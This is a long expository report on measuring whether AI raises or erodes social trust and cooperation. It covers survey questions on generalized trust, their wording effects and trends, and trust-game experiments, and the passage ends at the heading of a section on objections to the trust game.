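# Measuring whether AI raises or erodes trust and cooperation in society

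## Trust, trustworthiness and cooperation, and how AI could change them

Trust is the attitude of someone who accepts the risk of depending on another person, expecting that person not to let them down. A buyer who pays before the parcel arrives is trusting the seller. Social scientists measure trust mainly through surveys and through experiments in which people play games for money. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now write letters, speak in cloned voices, give advice and act on their users' behalf in dealings that used to involve only people. Whether this raises or lowers trust, and whether existing measures could detect the change, depends first on which of several related quantities we mean by "trust".

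### Terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical literature, treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Trusting people means relying on their competence and willingness, usually in a particular matter, and being open to betrayal by them. For example, one can trust a colleague to keep a secret but not to meet a deadline. Trustworthiness is how reliably a person or organization does what others count on them to do. It can change while trust stays the same, as when a careful accountant becomes careless and the clients have not yet noticed.

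Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Surveys usually try to measure it with the standard trust question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or one can't be too careful. Particularized trust is trust in people one knows or who belong to one's own group. Someone who leaves a spare key with a neighbor but never opens the door to a stranger has high particularized trust and low generalized trust. One can also change without the other. After a run of scam calls, a family may grow warier of unknown callers while its members trust one another as much as before.

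Institutional confidence is trust in bodies such as government, courts, police, media or science. It can differ from trust in other people, since a citizen may think the courts are corrupt but the neighbours are decent. It can also differ from one institution to another. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman charted how the share of American adults with a great deal of confidence in the people running nine institutions changed between 1966 and 1980. The share fell for seven of the institutions, including major companies, the military and Congress. It ended roughly where it began for the press and rose for television news.

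Trust in AI is the willingness to rely on an AI system or its maker. Pollsters often ask about it, but these polls don't measure how much people trust each other. For example, a shopkeeper may let a chatbot draft her letters without coming to trust her customers any more or less.

Cooperation is behaviour in which people give something up or take a risk to produce a benefit shared with others. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) also uses the word for behaviour, specifically actions that support a joint outcome, so that it can apply to people and machines without implying that they have the same motives.

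Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* that a society can function well without much trust because other arrangements support cooperation. Business partners who can sue each other don't need to trust each other to trade. An employer who monitors staff can give them great responsibility without trusting them, and in a small community, concern for reputation may lead people to keep agreements. They also argue that distrust can be useful because it moves people to build institutions that make cooperation safe. Their example is the American founders, whose distrust of government led them to design checks and balances.

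If monitoring can replace trust, the amount of monitoring might measure trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a mathematical model on that idea. Two agents meet repeatedly, and checking whether the other cooperated in the last round slightly reduces an agent's payoff. Some agents check every round and copy the partner's last move. Others check every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the uncooperative ones by a set margin. They then cooperate and check only occasionally, but return to checking every round if they catch the partner cheating. The model defines the level of trust as the share of agents who relax their checking in this way, and measures cooperation separately as the share of cooperative moves.

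Trust in this sense raised cooperation most where the temptation to cheat was strong. It helped least in games where the main difficulty was coordination, but it did help there when agents sometimes made mistakes, because an agent who isn't checking doesn't retaliate for an accident. The model covers trust in a known partner, which is closer to particularized than to generalized trust. It still gives us a precise way to describe a situation that matters later in this report, in which people deal with one another as much as ever but check far more.

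### Warranted trust

Whether a fall in trust is bad depends partly on whether the trust was warranted, meaning that it matched how trustworthy those trusted actually were. Philosophers also call trust "warranted" when it rests on good evidence, and trust can be warranted in this sense but not the first. For example, an investor who trusts a company after studying its skilfully forged accounts has good evidence that the company is trustworthy, even though it isn't.

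The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made the best-known case for looking at trustworthiness first. In her half of the British Academy briefing *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), she called it foolish to aim simply for more trust in institutions and argued that the proper aim is "well placed trust and well placed mistrust". Her example is Bernard Madoff, the financier who took billions of dollars from hundreds of people over almost two decades. His investors trusted him, but they needed a way to judge his honesty, competence and reliability. O'Neill stresses how hard such judgments are when one side knows much more than the other.

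O'Neill is also sceptical that there is a general crisis of trust. Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill* quotes her remark that people may say they distrust hospital consultants, yet still want their operations and are cross about delays. In her view, the supposed crisis may appear mostly in survey answers, and much less in whether people actually withdraw their trust.

Her argument makes it harder to use trust as a measure of AI's effects. If AI makes unknown callers less honest on average, a fall in trust in them would be the correct response, and a survey that found no change in trust would be the worrying result.

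Even when each person is right to distrust others, distrust can leave everybody poorer, because exchanges that used to happen no longer do. The economist George Akerlof (1970) showed this with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every sale would benefit both sides. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer. Since that is always less than the price, each buyer is right to refuse, and no cars are sold.

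Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty in general includes both the money cheats take and the legitimate business they drive out. Coleman adds that when people withdraw trust, they lose the gains they had expected, and the leader or firm they had trusted loses the money, time or freedom of action needed to perform well. An institution may thus do worse because people have lost confidence in it, which then makes their loss of confidence look warranted.

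Coleman also thought that people who withdraw trust from one place tend to put it somewhere else, as Poles did when they turned from the ruling party to the trade union Solidarity. He supported this with examples rather than a test, but it suggests checking whether particularized trust rises when people pull back from strangers.

### A worked example

Coleman treats trusting as a bet, which lets us put numbers on the disagreement. Let *P* be the chance that the other person is trustworthy, *G* the gain if they are and *L* the loss if they are not. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust when *P*/(1 − *P*) is greater than *L*/*G*.

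A small fall in honesty can cause a large fall in cooperation. Suppose a stranger proposes a deal by phone or message, and the person approached gains 10 by trusting an honest stranger but loses 100 by trusting a dishonest one. Trusting is worthwhile on average only if the chance of honesty exceeds 100/110, or about 91%. If 95% of such approaches are honest, trusting everyone yields an average gain of 4.5 per approach (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), and 95 of every 100 approaches end in an honest exchange. If AI-made fraud then lowers the honest share to 90%, trusting everyone yields an average loss of 1 (0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100), so the rational policy is to refuse all strangers. Honesty has fallen by five percentage points, and honest exchanges have fallen from 95 per 100 approaches to none.

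The example partly supports both O'Neill and Akerlof. Across a hundred approaches, people who kept trusting would lose 100 in total, while those who refused would lose nothing, so distrust is the better choice and persuading people to trust would harm them. But those who refuse are still 450 worse off than before the fraud arrived, and the honest strangers have also lost what they would have gained from the deals.

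The honest share in the example can fall without anyone becoming less honest. If 95 honest approaches used to come with 5 fraudulent ones, cheap tools that let the same few fraudsters make 10 or 11 attempts would bring the honest share down to about 90%. "Most people can be trusted" would be as true as before, but the people who get in touch would be a less representative sample of people in general.

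The decision also depends on what people believe the honest share is. If it stays at 95% but alarming news persuades everyone that it is 90%, they still refuse all strangers, and needlessly lose the 450. A survey of trust or a count of completed deals would give the same result whether the honest share had fallen or people only believed it had. Telling warranted distrust from a scare would require separate information about how honest the approaches were, such as the rate of fraud among them.

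The sudden collapse comes from giving everyone the same stakes. A person with only 50 to lose has a threshold of 50/60, about 83%, and would keep trusting. A person with 200 to lose has a threshold of just over 95% and would have refused strangers from the start. In a real population, the fall in cooperation would depend on how many people have thresholds between 90% and 95%, and could be small.

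People can also check. Add a reliable check that costs 6 and exposes every fraud before any harm is done, and the average results per approach are these:

| Share of approaches that are honest | Trust everyone | Check everyone | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +4.5 | +3.5 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.0 | +3.0 | 0 |

At 95% honesty, it is best to trust without checking. At 90%, it is best to check everyone, and all 90 honest exchanges then go ahead. Cooperation has barely dropped, but trust, as Perret and colleagues define it, has vanished. Neither figure shows the loss from checking, which leaves people with 3 per approach instead of 4.5. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara (2026) calls this kind of loss an "epistemic tax", meaning the added friction and expense of establishing what happened and who said what.

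### How AI could act on trust and cooperation

Fraud is only one route. In their review of research on people and machines, Yasseri and colleagues conclude that AI neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation, and that the effect depends on the setting. Several routes may be open at once and pull in opposite directions, so an unchanged national average could conceal a good deal of movement. These are the main ones:

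- Impersonation and fraud become cheaper when anyone can clone a voice or invent a plausible person. A larger share of approaches from strangers is then dishonest, and messages that seem to come from friends or officials lose their value as proof of who sent them.
- Doubt about what is real can spread from fakes to genuine recordings and documents. Ferrara argues that audiences may then rationally default to suspicion, and that people caught doing wrong can dismiss true evidence as fabricated.
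- Delegating decisions to AI may make dishonesty easier, since a program may carry out an instruction that a human agent would refuse. Under other conditions delegation may lead people to more generous choices.
- AI may replace human contact, as when someone asks a chatbot for help instead of a colleague or a neighbour. People would then have fewer occasions to find out that others are willing to help them.
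- Job loss, or the fear of it, could turn people against the governments and employers they hold responsible. It could also set workers against one another if they compete for fewer places.
- Better public services could raise institutional confidence. If an office uses AI to answer sooner and make fewer mistakes, its users have good reason to rely on it more.
- Cheaper verification would let people deal safely with strangers they now avoid, for example by having an AI assistant look over a contract or a repair bill. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) raises this possibility for customers of experts who know more than they do.
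- Mediation and translation by AI could help people settle disputes, or work together without a common language. This might widen the circle of people with whom someone has had a good experience, and generalized trust could grow from there.

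## Survey questions about trust in other people

Most of what researchers know about generalized trust comes from a single question: "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted or that ..." This wording comes from the codebook entry for *trustnv*, one of several versions of the question in the General Social Survey (GSS). NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run the GSS among American adults since 1972. Researchers usually report the percentage of people who answer that most people can be trusted.

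### Origin and spread

Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias*, trace the question to Noelle-Neumann, who formulated it in Germany in 1948. The political scientist Eric Uslaner writes in *The Generalized Trust Questions in the 2006 ANES Pilot Study* that it reached the United States through Rosenberg's 1956 surveys of college students. The Civic Culture study, which covered five countries in 1960, was the first national survey to include it.

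The World Values Survey has included the question since 1981, with the second half worded slightly differently, as "you need to be very careful". The Afrobarometer, the Asian Barometer and Latinobarómetro use it too. The European Social Survey keeps both halves but asks people to place themselves between them on a scale from 0 to 10. According to GESIS's *Social Trust Scale (ESS)*, a guide to that survey's trust items, every round has included those items. Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, uses the two-answer version in its surveys.

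### The American trend

The GSS provides the longest continuous American series. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of adults who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. A much larger Pew survey of almost 37,000 people, conducted between July 2023 and March 2024, again found 34%.

Later GSS figures are lower. Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, which analyzes the survey's data, puts trust at 26% in 2022 and 24.8% in 2024. These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because the GSS moved partly online after 2018. Still, Pew and the GSS, both large surveys of the same country, differ by about nine percentage points at about the same time, which is three-quarters of the total fall between 1972 and 2018. Trust has been flat since 2018 according to Pew, but has dropped to a record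 low according to the GSS.

Generative AI cannot explain most of the recent fall to that low in the GSS. Nearly all of the fall had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to a mass public, came out only at the end of November that year. From 2022 to 2024, when chatbots were spreading fast, the GSS figure fell by about one point.

Much of the long decline seems to come from one generation replacing another. Silver and colleagues find that each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before, so the average falls as older people die, even if nobody changes their mind. Trust also differs widely between racial and ethnic groups. In Pew's survey, 40% of White and 38% of Asian Americans said most people can be trusted, compared with 23% of Hispanic and 21% of Black Americans. Some of this difference may reflect experience, since people who have lost a job or faced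 discrimination have reason to be warier.

Charts that go back further show a steeper fall, but they mix two questions. In Lane Kenworthy's *Trust* (2025), the American line drops sharply between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. The figures up to 1964 come from an older yes-or-no NORC question, "Do you think most people can be trusted?" NORC asked part of its sample the older question again in 1983, and Uslaner reports that far more people gave the trusting answer than when they could also answer that you can't be too careful. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of question.

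A newer series from the polling company Gallup also shows a decline, but it measures only trust in the American people's democratic judgment. People can lose this trust and still trust their neighbours in everyday matters. Scribner (2026) reports in *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* that 54% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in that judgment in 2024, compared with 53% in 2025 and 51% in 2026.

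### How the wording changes the answer

Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, which accompanies the essay by Silver and colleagues, compares three ways of asking Americans about trust. With the standard question, about a third say most people can be trusted. When the alternative answer is that most people "cannot be trusted", the share rises to 55%. A third version asks how much most people can be trusted and offers four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". About six in ten choose one of the top two.

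Neither alternative shows a fall in recent years. The share choosing "can be trusted" over "cannot be trusted" was 52% in 2018 and 55% in February 2025, and the four-answer version gave about the same result in 2018 and 2025. If generative AI had caused a collapse in trust by early 2025, it should have shown up in the answers. A small change, or a fall that some other influence cancelled out, could easily have gone unnoticed.

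Even when a question's wording stays the same, the answers offered can greatly change the measured level of trust. Interviewers record "it depends" when people volunteer it, but a web questionnaire has to either display that answer or leave it out. *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the GSS randomly assigned web respondents to versions with or without "it depends". In 2022, 31.6% of those who saw only the two standard answers chose trust. Among those who also saw "it depends", 16.6% chose trust and 39.3% chose "it depends".

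The two versions also gave different estimates of change. Between 2021 and 2022, the trusting share fell from 38.5% to 31.6% among people who saw two answers, and from 17.4% to 16.6% among those who saw three. Sampling error could explain part of the gap. We would also expect this gap if the change came mainly from undecided people, who have to pick a side when they see two answers but can stay in the middle when they see three.

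The General Social Survey (GSS) asked two more versions of the question in 2024. One, described in the codebook entry for *cantrust*, splits each standard answer into "almost always" and "usually". The other, *trppl*, uses a scale from 0 to 10. The table lists both alongside the other versions. The two 2024 percentages are approximate because they come from raw counts of people who answered, without weighting to match the population.

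| Answers offered | Source and date | Share trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Can be trusted / can't be too careful | Silver and colleagues, 2023–24 | 34% |
| The same two answers, on the web | Sparkman and colleagues, 2022 | 32% |
| The same, with "it depends" displayed | Sparkman and colleagues, 2022 | 17% |
| Almost always or usually trusted / usually or almost always can't be too careful | General Social Survey, 2024 | 37% |
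| Scale from 0 to 10, counting 6 and above | General Social Survey, 2024 | 30% |
| Can be trusted / cannot be trusted | Pew Research Center, 2025 | 55% |
| A great deal, a fair amount / not too much, not at all | Pew Research Center, 2025 | about 60% |

Between a sixth and three-fifths of Americans say they trust most people, depending on the question. No single figure is the true level of trust. A repeated survey can show how trust changes, but only while the question and answer options stay the same.

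Earlier questions in a survey can also affect answers about trust. Uslaner notes that the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters, has consistently found more trust than the GSS (42.3% versus 38.2% in 2004). He thinks this is probably because the ANES asks about trust after questions on topics such as volunteering and community work, which put people in a generous frame of mind. *What Do Survey Measures of Trust Actually Measure* adds that answers are also influenced by the respondent's mood and the habit of answering a run of similar questions in similar ways. A survey that added questions about AI scams just before the trust question could therefore record a fall in trust even if people's actual trust had not changed.

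### Two answers or a scale

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the two-answer format. For *Measuring Generalized Trust*, Lundmark, Gilljam and Dahlberg (2015) ran two experiments, one with 12,009 volunteers and the other with a random sample of 2,947 people. They varied the number of points on the scale and the wording of the question. The standard "fully balanced" wording mentions both trust and caution, while a "minimally balanced" wording asks only whether it is possible to trust people. They concluded that the minimally balanced wording works best, with a scale of seven or eleven points.

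A scale is useful for detecting gradual change. Someone whose answer falls from 8 to 6 has become warier, but would probably give the same answer as before if the question had only two options.

Uslaner argues that long scales demand finer judgments than people can make, so answers cluster in the middle. In a Romanian survey that asked the question both ways, people who had said you can't be too careful were almost three times as likely as trusting people to choose the midpoint. The 2024 GSS counts give his argument some support. Of the 1,535 people who placed themselves on the scale, 342 chose 5 and 280 chose 0, so 41% of the answers fell on two of the eleven points. Some of the people who chose 5 may be like those who choose "it depends" when they can.

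He also tested questions that ask for frequencies or percentages. Among people who said they could trust no more than 10% of their fellow citizens all of the time, 36% had also said that most people can be trusted. These answers may not contradict each other, because "all of the time" is a strict standard. But they show that a question that looks more precise can measure something else.

He also argues for continuity. National surveys have asked the standard question since 1960, and changing the wording would start a new series. This is a strong reason to keep it when trying to detect an effect of AI, because a new question would have no data from before AI spread. A survey can still add a scale alongside the old question, as the GSS did in 2024.

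### Trust or caution

Critics have long complained that the two halves of the standard question aren't opposites. The sociologist Robert Wuthnow, whose survey Uslaner describes, asked about them separately. 62% of respondents agreed that most people can be trusted, and 71% agreed that you can't be too careful. Two-thirds of those who agreed with the first statement also agreed with the second, so about 41% of all respondents held both views.

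A person can reasonably believe both that most people can be trusted and that you need to be very careful in dealing with people. In the worked example of strangers proposing deals, when 90% of approaches were honest, most of the people getting in touch could be trusted, but someone with 100 to lose was still right to refuse them all or to check each one. Such a person has to pick one answer to the standard question, and their choice may depend on how much they have to lose.

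AI could give people good reason to be more careful without lowering their opinion of others. For example, banks and police might tell everyone to hang up on any caller who asks for money, because software can now imitate a relative's voice. If enough people who believe both that "most people can be trusted" and that "you can't be too careful" then switched their answer to the second, the standard measure would show a fall in generalized trust. Pew's version with "cannot be trusted" should be less prone to this problem, because caution isn't one of the answers.

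The long decline in Americans' trust is ambiguous in the same way. When NORC repeated its yes-or-no question in 1983, 443 people (58%) said yes and 326 said no, according to the codebook entry for the General Social Survey's *trusty*. That is close to the 55% that Pew found in 2025 with "can be trusted" and "cannot be trusted". The comparison is rough because the wordings differ, the 1983 counts are unweighted, and NORC used interviewers while Pew's respondents mostly answered online. Still, Americans may have grown more careful since the 1980s without coming to think much worse of one another.

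One remedy is to offer caution and distrust as separate answers. *Trauma and Trust*, a study of refugees, let people choose from "most people can be trusted", "it depends", "cannot be too careful" and "most people cannot be trusted". In the main analysis, the researchers combined the last three, which removed the distinction. A survey series that reported all four answers separately would show whether people were moving towards caution or towards distrust.

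Defenders of the standard question reply that people understand it well enough. Uslaner cites a test in 2000 in which respondents explained aloud what the question meant to them. Most had little difficulty, and they tended to describe a general outlook on the world rather than particular experiences. He also notes that when the ANES asked the same people the question in 2004 and 2006, 75% gave the same answer both times, which suggests a settled attitude. Pew got a similar figure over five years.

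That figure can overstate how many respondents have fixed views, because someone who tossed a coin each time would repeat their answer half the time. If half of the respondents had fixed views and the other half answered at random, 75% would give the same answer twice.

Pew offers a different defence, that the same groups are less trusting on both the "too careful" and the "cannot be trusted" versions of the question. These groups are women, younger people, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with less education or lower incomes. This is good evidence that the questions measure something in common, and it supports using any of them to compare groups. It is weaker support for using them to track change over time. A wave of fraud could make every group more careful by the same amount, which would lower trust on the standard "too careful" question but not on the other, without changing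 the differences between groups.

The standard question may also be slow to show any effect of AI. Uslaner thinks generalized trust is a value that people learn from their parents and mostly keep. If he is right, a bad experience with an AI-made fake would hardly change an adult's answer, and the effect of AI would appear mainly as children grew up. Other researchers, such as Brehm and Rahn, think generalized trust responds to how people and institutions behave, in which case the answers should change sooner.

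### Whom people have in mind

The question leaves "most people" undefined. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked half of their respondents about "most people" and the other half about "people in your local area". All respondents then described in their own words who had come to mind. A substantial number had thought of people they knew personally, and these respondents reported much more trust than those who had thought of people in general. The question was therefore partly measuring particularized trust instead of the generalized trust it was meant to measure.

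Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures*, report that 42% of the answers in that study referred to known people and 22% to unknown people. In 2021 they ran a similar test with 1,500 Americans from an online panel, who answered several trust questions and said who had come to mind for each. When asked about "most people", 31% had thought of someone they knew. The share was still 30% for "people you meet for the first time", perhaps because some respondents remembered first meeting people who later became friends. It fell to 13% for "a total stranger".

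The effect on the results was modest in this sample. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who thought of someone they knew scored about 6 points higher on the "most people" question than those who didn't. If 13% had thought of someone they knew, instead of 31%, the average would have been only about one point lower. This estimate assumes that thinking of someone they knew raised people's scores, but trusting people may instead be more likely to think of someone they know.

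Bodor, Hegedüs and Grünhut (2025), in *Content Validity of Conventional Questionnaire-based Measurement of Trust*, compared people's answers to the standard question, which asks whether most people can be trusted, with the same people's answers to other sets of trust questions. A significant proportion of those the standard question classed as trusting did not show generalized trust on the other measures. Kim and Kim, in *Defining and Measuring Generalized Trust*, used data from the Netherlands, France and Japan to compare answers to the "most people" question with answers to a question about trust in strangers. The results differed significantly, and Kim and Kim concluded that respondents don't all have the same group in mind when asked about "most people".

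The questions are just as vague about what people are being trusted to do. Ermisch and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring people's trust*, complain that the answers don't show what action or stakes respondents have in mind. One person may be thinking about asking for directions and another about lending money. Landesvatter and Bauer tried questions that name the action, such as trusting a stranger to repay a loan of a thousand dollars or to look after a child. People expressed less trust on these, probably because more was at stake. Such questions could be useful for studying AI, since they could name the dealings between people that it is most likely to affect.

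### When "most people" includes online accounts

Suppose a woman answers the standard question in 2019 and again in 2026. In 2019 she thinks of people in shops and on trains, and says that most people can be trusted. By 2026 she spends much of her day among anonymous online accounts, many of which try to sell her something or turn out to be automated. She now counts those accounts among "most people" and says you can't be too careful. She still trusts people on trains as much as she did in 2019, and she would have distrusted such accounts then if anyone had asked.

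Her answer has changed because the question now means something different to her. If generalized trust is a belief about people, distrust of automated accounts isn't evidence of lower trust, because the accounts aren't people. Even when people are behind the accounts, a few dishonest people can run many of them, just as a few fraudsters could make many of the approaches in the worked example.

If the accounts had instead led her to think that the crowd on the train would behave just as badly given anonymity, her trust in people would have fallen, and her answer to the standard question would correctly reflect that.

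A shift in whom people picture when they answer could change a national average substantially. Suppose 40% of those who picture people met face to face give the trusting answer, but only 10% of those who picture online accounts do. If the share picturing accounts rises from 5% to 25%, the national figure falls from 38.5% to 32.5%, even though trust within each group has not changed. That six-point fall is half as large as the one the GSS recorded between 1972 and 2018. The effect depends on the gap in trust between the two groups, which is 30 points in this invented example. With a gap of 6 points, like the one Landesvatter and Bauer found between known and unknown people, the same shift would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

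Survey organizations could tell these cases apart by asking a random part of each year's sample who came to mind, as Sturgis and Smith did. They could also ask separately about trust in a stranger met in person, an unknown caller and an anonymous account. If trust in the stranger met in person held steady while the standard measure fell, a change in whom people picture, or in how careful they feel they must be, would explain the drop better than a loss of faith in people.

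## Trust games and other experiments on cooperation

In economic experiments on trust and cooperation, the experimenter gives people real money, pairs them with partners they usually cannot identify, and records what they do. The experimenter therefore sets who the partner is and what is at stake, whereas people answering a survey question about trust decide for themselves whom they have in mind and what is at stake. Researchers have run experiments on cooperation since the 1950s, which provides a second long record alongside the surveys.

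### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the trust game in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). Two strangers, a sender and a receiver, start with the same sum of money. They then play one round:

1. The sender decides how much of the money to send, from nothing to all of it.
2. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to the receiver.
3. The receiver decides how much of the tripled money to return, from nothing to all of it.

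The game ends there, so the sender has no chance to punish a receiver who keeps everything.

Suppose both start with $10 and the sender sends $6. The receiver gets $18 and now has $28. If the receiver returns $9, the sender finishes with $13 and the receiver with $19, and both have gained. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with $4 and the receiver with $28. In general, if each starts with *y*, the sender sends *s* and the receiver returns *r*, the sender ends with *y* − *s* + *r* and the receiver with *y* + 3*s* − *r*.

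Each dollar sent adds two dollars to the total, so the pair earns most when the sender sends everything. But a receiver who cared only about money would keep it all, and a sender who foresaw this would send nothing. Few people play that way. In *Understanding Trust* (2013), Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales had 502 business students in Chicago play both roles. Only 53 sent nothing, and 90% returned something.

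Researchers usually measure trust by the amount sent and trustworthiness by the share returned. Trustworthiness is hard to measure with a survey because, as Ermisch and colleagues point out, everyone would claim to be trustworthy. Researchers can also check whether trust was warranted by comparing what senders risk with what they get back.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Two older games, both social dilemmas, measure cooperation. *The Cooperation Databank*, which describes a large collection of such experiments, defines a social dilemma as a situation where each person does best by exploiting a cooperative partner, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

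In one form of the prisoner's dilemma, two players have $10 each and decide at the same time whether to keep it or give it to the other. The experimenter doubles any gift. Each player ends with $20 if both give and $10 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other with $30. A player always earns $10 more by keeping the money, whatever the other does. Researchers count giving as cooperation. A player who keeps the money may be greedy, or may only fear that the other will keep theirs.

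The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Sapienza and colleagues put their students in groups of eight, gave each $50, and let each contribute all of it or none. For every $50 contributed, each member received $15. If all eight contributed, each would end with $120, compared with $50 if nobody did. But a student who kept the $50 while the other seven contributed would end with $155.

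The students also said whether they would contribute if none of the others did, if one did, and so on up to seven. About 47% would never contribute, and another 49% would contribute once enough of the others did. The second group's cooperation depends on what they expect other people to do, so even a false rumor that others had stopped contributing could lower it.

Such cooperation also tends to decline over many rounds, because people contribute less after seeing others contribute nothing. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) found that a significant share of people who began by matching others' cooperation stopped cooperating altogether during the experiment, and that the opposite change was rare. A cooperation rate from a single round is therefore hard to compare with one from the end of a long series.

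Some evidence suggests that the different games measure a common tendency. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Those who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others and to express more trust in strangers.

### Does stated trust predict behaviour?

If people who say that most people can be trusted also send more money in trust games, the surveys and the games support each other. In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) tested this with Harvard undergraduates. They gave 258 students a survey, and three to four weeks later 196 of them played a modified trust game. Partners met before playing. Only the sender started with money ($15), and the experimenters doubled the amount sent instead of tripling it. Half of the receivers could promise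 beforehand to return at least as much as they were sent.

Students who gave the trusting answer to the standard trust question sent only 22 cents more than those who said you can't be too careful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But as receivers, the trusting students returned about 11 percentage points more of the money available. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that the standard question may measure trustworthiness better than trust. They suggested that people judge others partly by their own conduct, so honest people assume others are honest too.

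The result for senders is weak because the margin of error around the 22 cents was about $2 in either direction. Trusting students might really have sent $2 more, about a sixth of the average amount. There was also little variation to explain, since 71% of senders sent the full $15.

More specific questions better predicted how much students sent. Students who disagreed with the statement "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed, but the question predicted the amount sent only when the partners were strangers. An index of past behaviour, such as lending money and leaving the door unlocked, also had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

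Glaeser and colleagues also used a second behavioural measure of trust, asking each student how much it would be worth to them if an assistant dropped an envelope containing $10, addressed to that student, in a public place. Students who expected passers-by to return the envelope should name a higher figure. The correlation between this measure and the amount sent in the trust game was only 0.16. Since the two behavioural measures are so weakly correlated, we shouldn't expect a survey question to predict either of them well.

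In Germany, Fehr and colleagues built a trust game into a national household survey. Both players started with 10 euros, and the experimenters doubled the money sent in each direction. According to Sapienza and colleagues, the result was the opposite of Harvard's, with survey measures of trust predicting how much people sent but not how trustworthy they were. *Measuring Trust* (Naef and Schupp, 2009) combined the German data with later samples that played similar games, for a total of about 1,660 senders. It replaced the standard question with four statements that separate trust from caution, two of which mention strangers. Responses to these statements had a small but statistically significant correlation of 0.12 with the amount sent.

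By contrast, trust in institutions and trust in known people barely correlated with the amount sent (0.02 and 0.01). The trust game therefore can't replace a measure of trust in institutions. If AI changed how much people trust courts or the press, the amounts sent might not change at all.

The German correlation is weak partly because survey answers that change over time can't predict a single decision about money very well. When Naef and Schupp put their trust statements to 193 people again six weeks later, the correlation between the first and second scores was only 0.48.

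Ermisch and colleagues used a simpler game in Britain. An interviewer gave the sender £10, which the sender could keep or pass on to a stranger. If the sender passed it on, the experimenters raised it to £40, and the stranger chose between returning £22 and keeping everything. Of 170 senders, 43% passed the money on, and half of the 84 receivers returned the £22. Answers to the standard trust question did not predict who would pass the money on. Among those who said most people can be trusted, 43.1% did so, compared with 42.7% of those who said you can't be too careful. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a true difference of up to about 16 points.

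Senders in both the Harvard and British experiments roughly broke even, so their trust was only just warranted in money terms. At Harvard, they sent $12.41 on average and got back $12.30. In Britain, those who passed on £10 got back £11 on average.

### Beliefs and preferences

Sapienza and colleagues argued that the results conflict because people send money partly based on how much they expect back and partly based on their preferences, such as a liking for risk or generosity. They count only the expectation as trust, and the standard question mostly measures that expectation.

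One trust game experiment gave each student sender $50, tripled whatever was sent, and asked the senders how much they expected back for every possible amount, paying them for accurate guesses. Students who said that most people can be trusted sent about $2.50 more than the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. After adjusting for what the students expected back, the difference shrank to about $1.60 and was no longer significant. Expectations still strongly predicted how much students sent. For each extra dollar they expected back if they sent all $50, students sent 15 cents more on average.

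Their results also help explain the Harvard finding. Students who returned more as receivers also expected others to return more when they were senders. In a group of similar people, such as students at one university, a person's own honesty is a fair guide to other people's. It is a worse guide across a whole country, which might be why stated trust didn't predict trustworthiness in Germany.

The British data partly support this account. Only 23% of senders who put their chances of repayment below 50–50 passed on the £10, compared with 69% of those who thought the chances were even. Expectations mattered a great deal, even though the standard question didn't predict the choice. But answers to that question reflected willingness to take risks as well as expectations. People who were willing to take risks in trusting strangers were more than twice as likely as others to say that most people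 can be trusted, even among people with similar expectations.

Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring trust*, showed that the version of the game also matters. They reproduced the Harvard result with the Harvard procedure, but when they used the original game, in which both players start with money, stated trust and the amount sent were significantly correlated. A likely reason is that when the partner starts with nothing, a fair-minded sender may send money just to even things out, whether or not they expect any back, which weakens the correlation between sending and trust.

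| Experiment | Who starts with money | Did people with more stated trust send more? |
|---|---|---|
| Glaeser and colleagues | Sender only | No clear difference |
| Naef and Schupp | Both | Yes, slightly |
| Ermisch and colleagues | Sender only | No clear difference |
| Sapienza and colleagues | Sender only | Slightly, on the edge of significance |
| Aksoy and colleagues, Harvard version | Sender only | No clear difference |
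| Aksoy and colleagues, original version | Both | Yes |

The table fits that explanation, but sample size could also explain the pattern. The Harvard analysis had 93 senders, usually too few to detect a correlation as small as the German one. Naef and Schupp also asked more precise questions. The safest reading is that stated trust and trusting behaviour are related, but too weakly for either to replace the other.

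### Objections to the trust game

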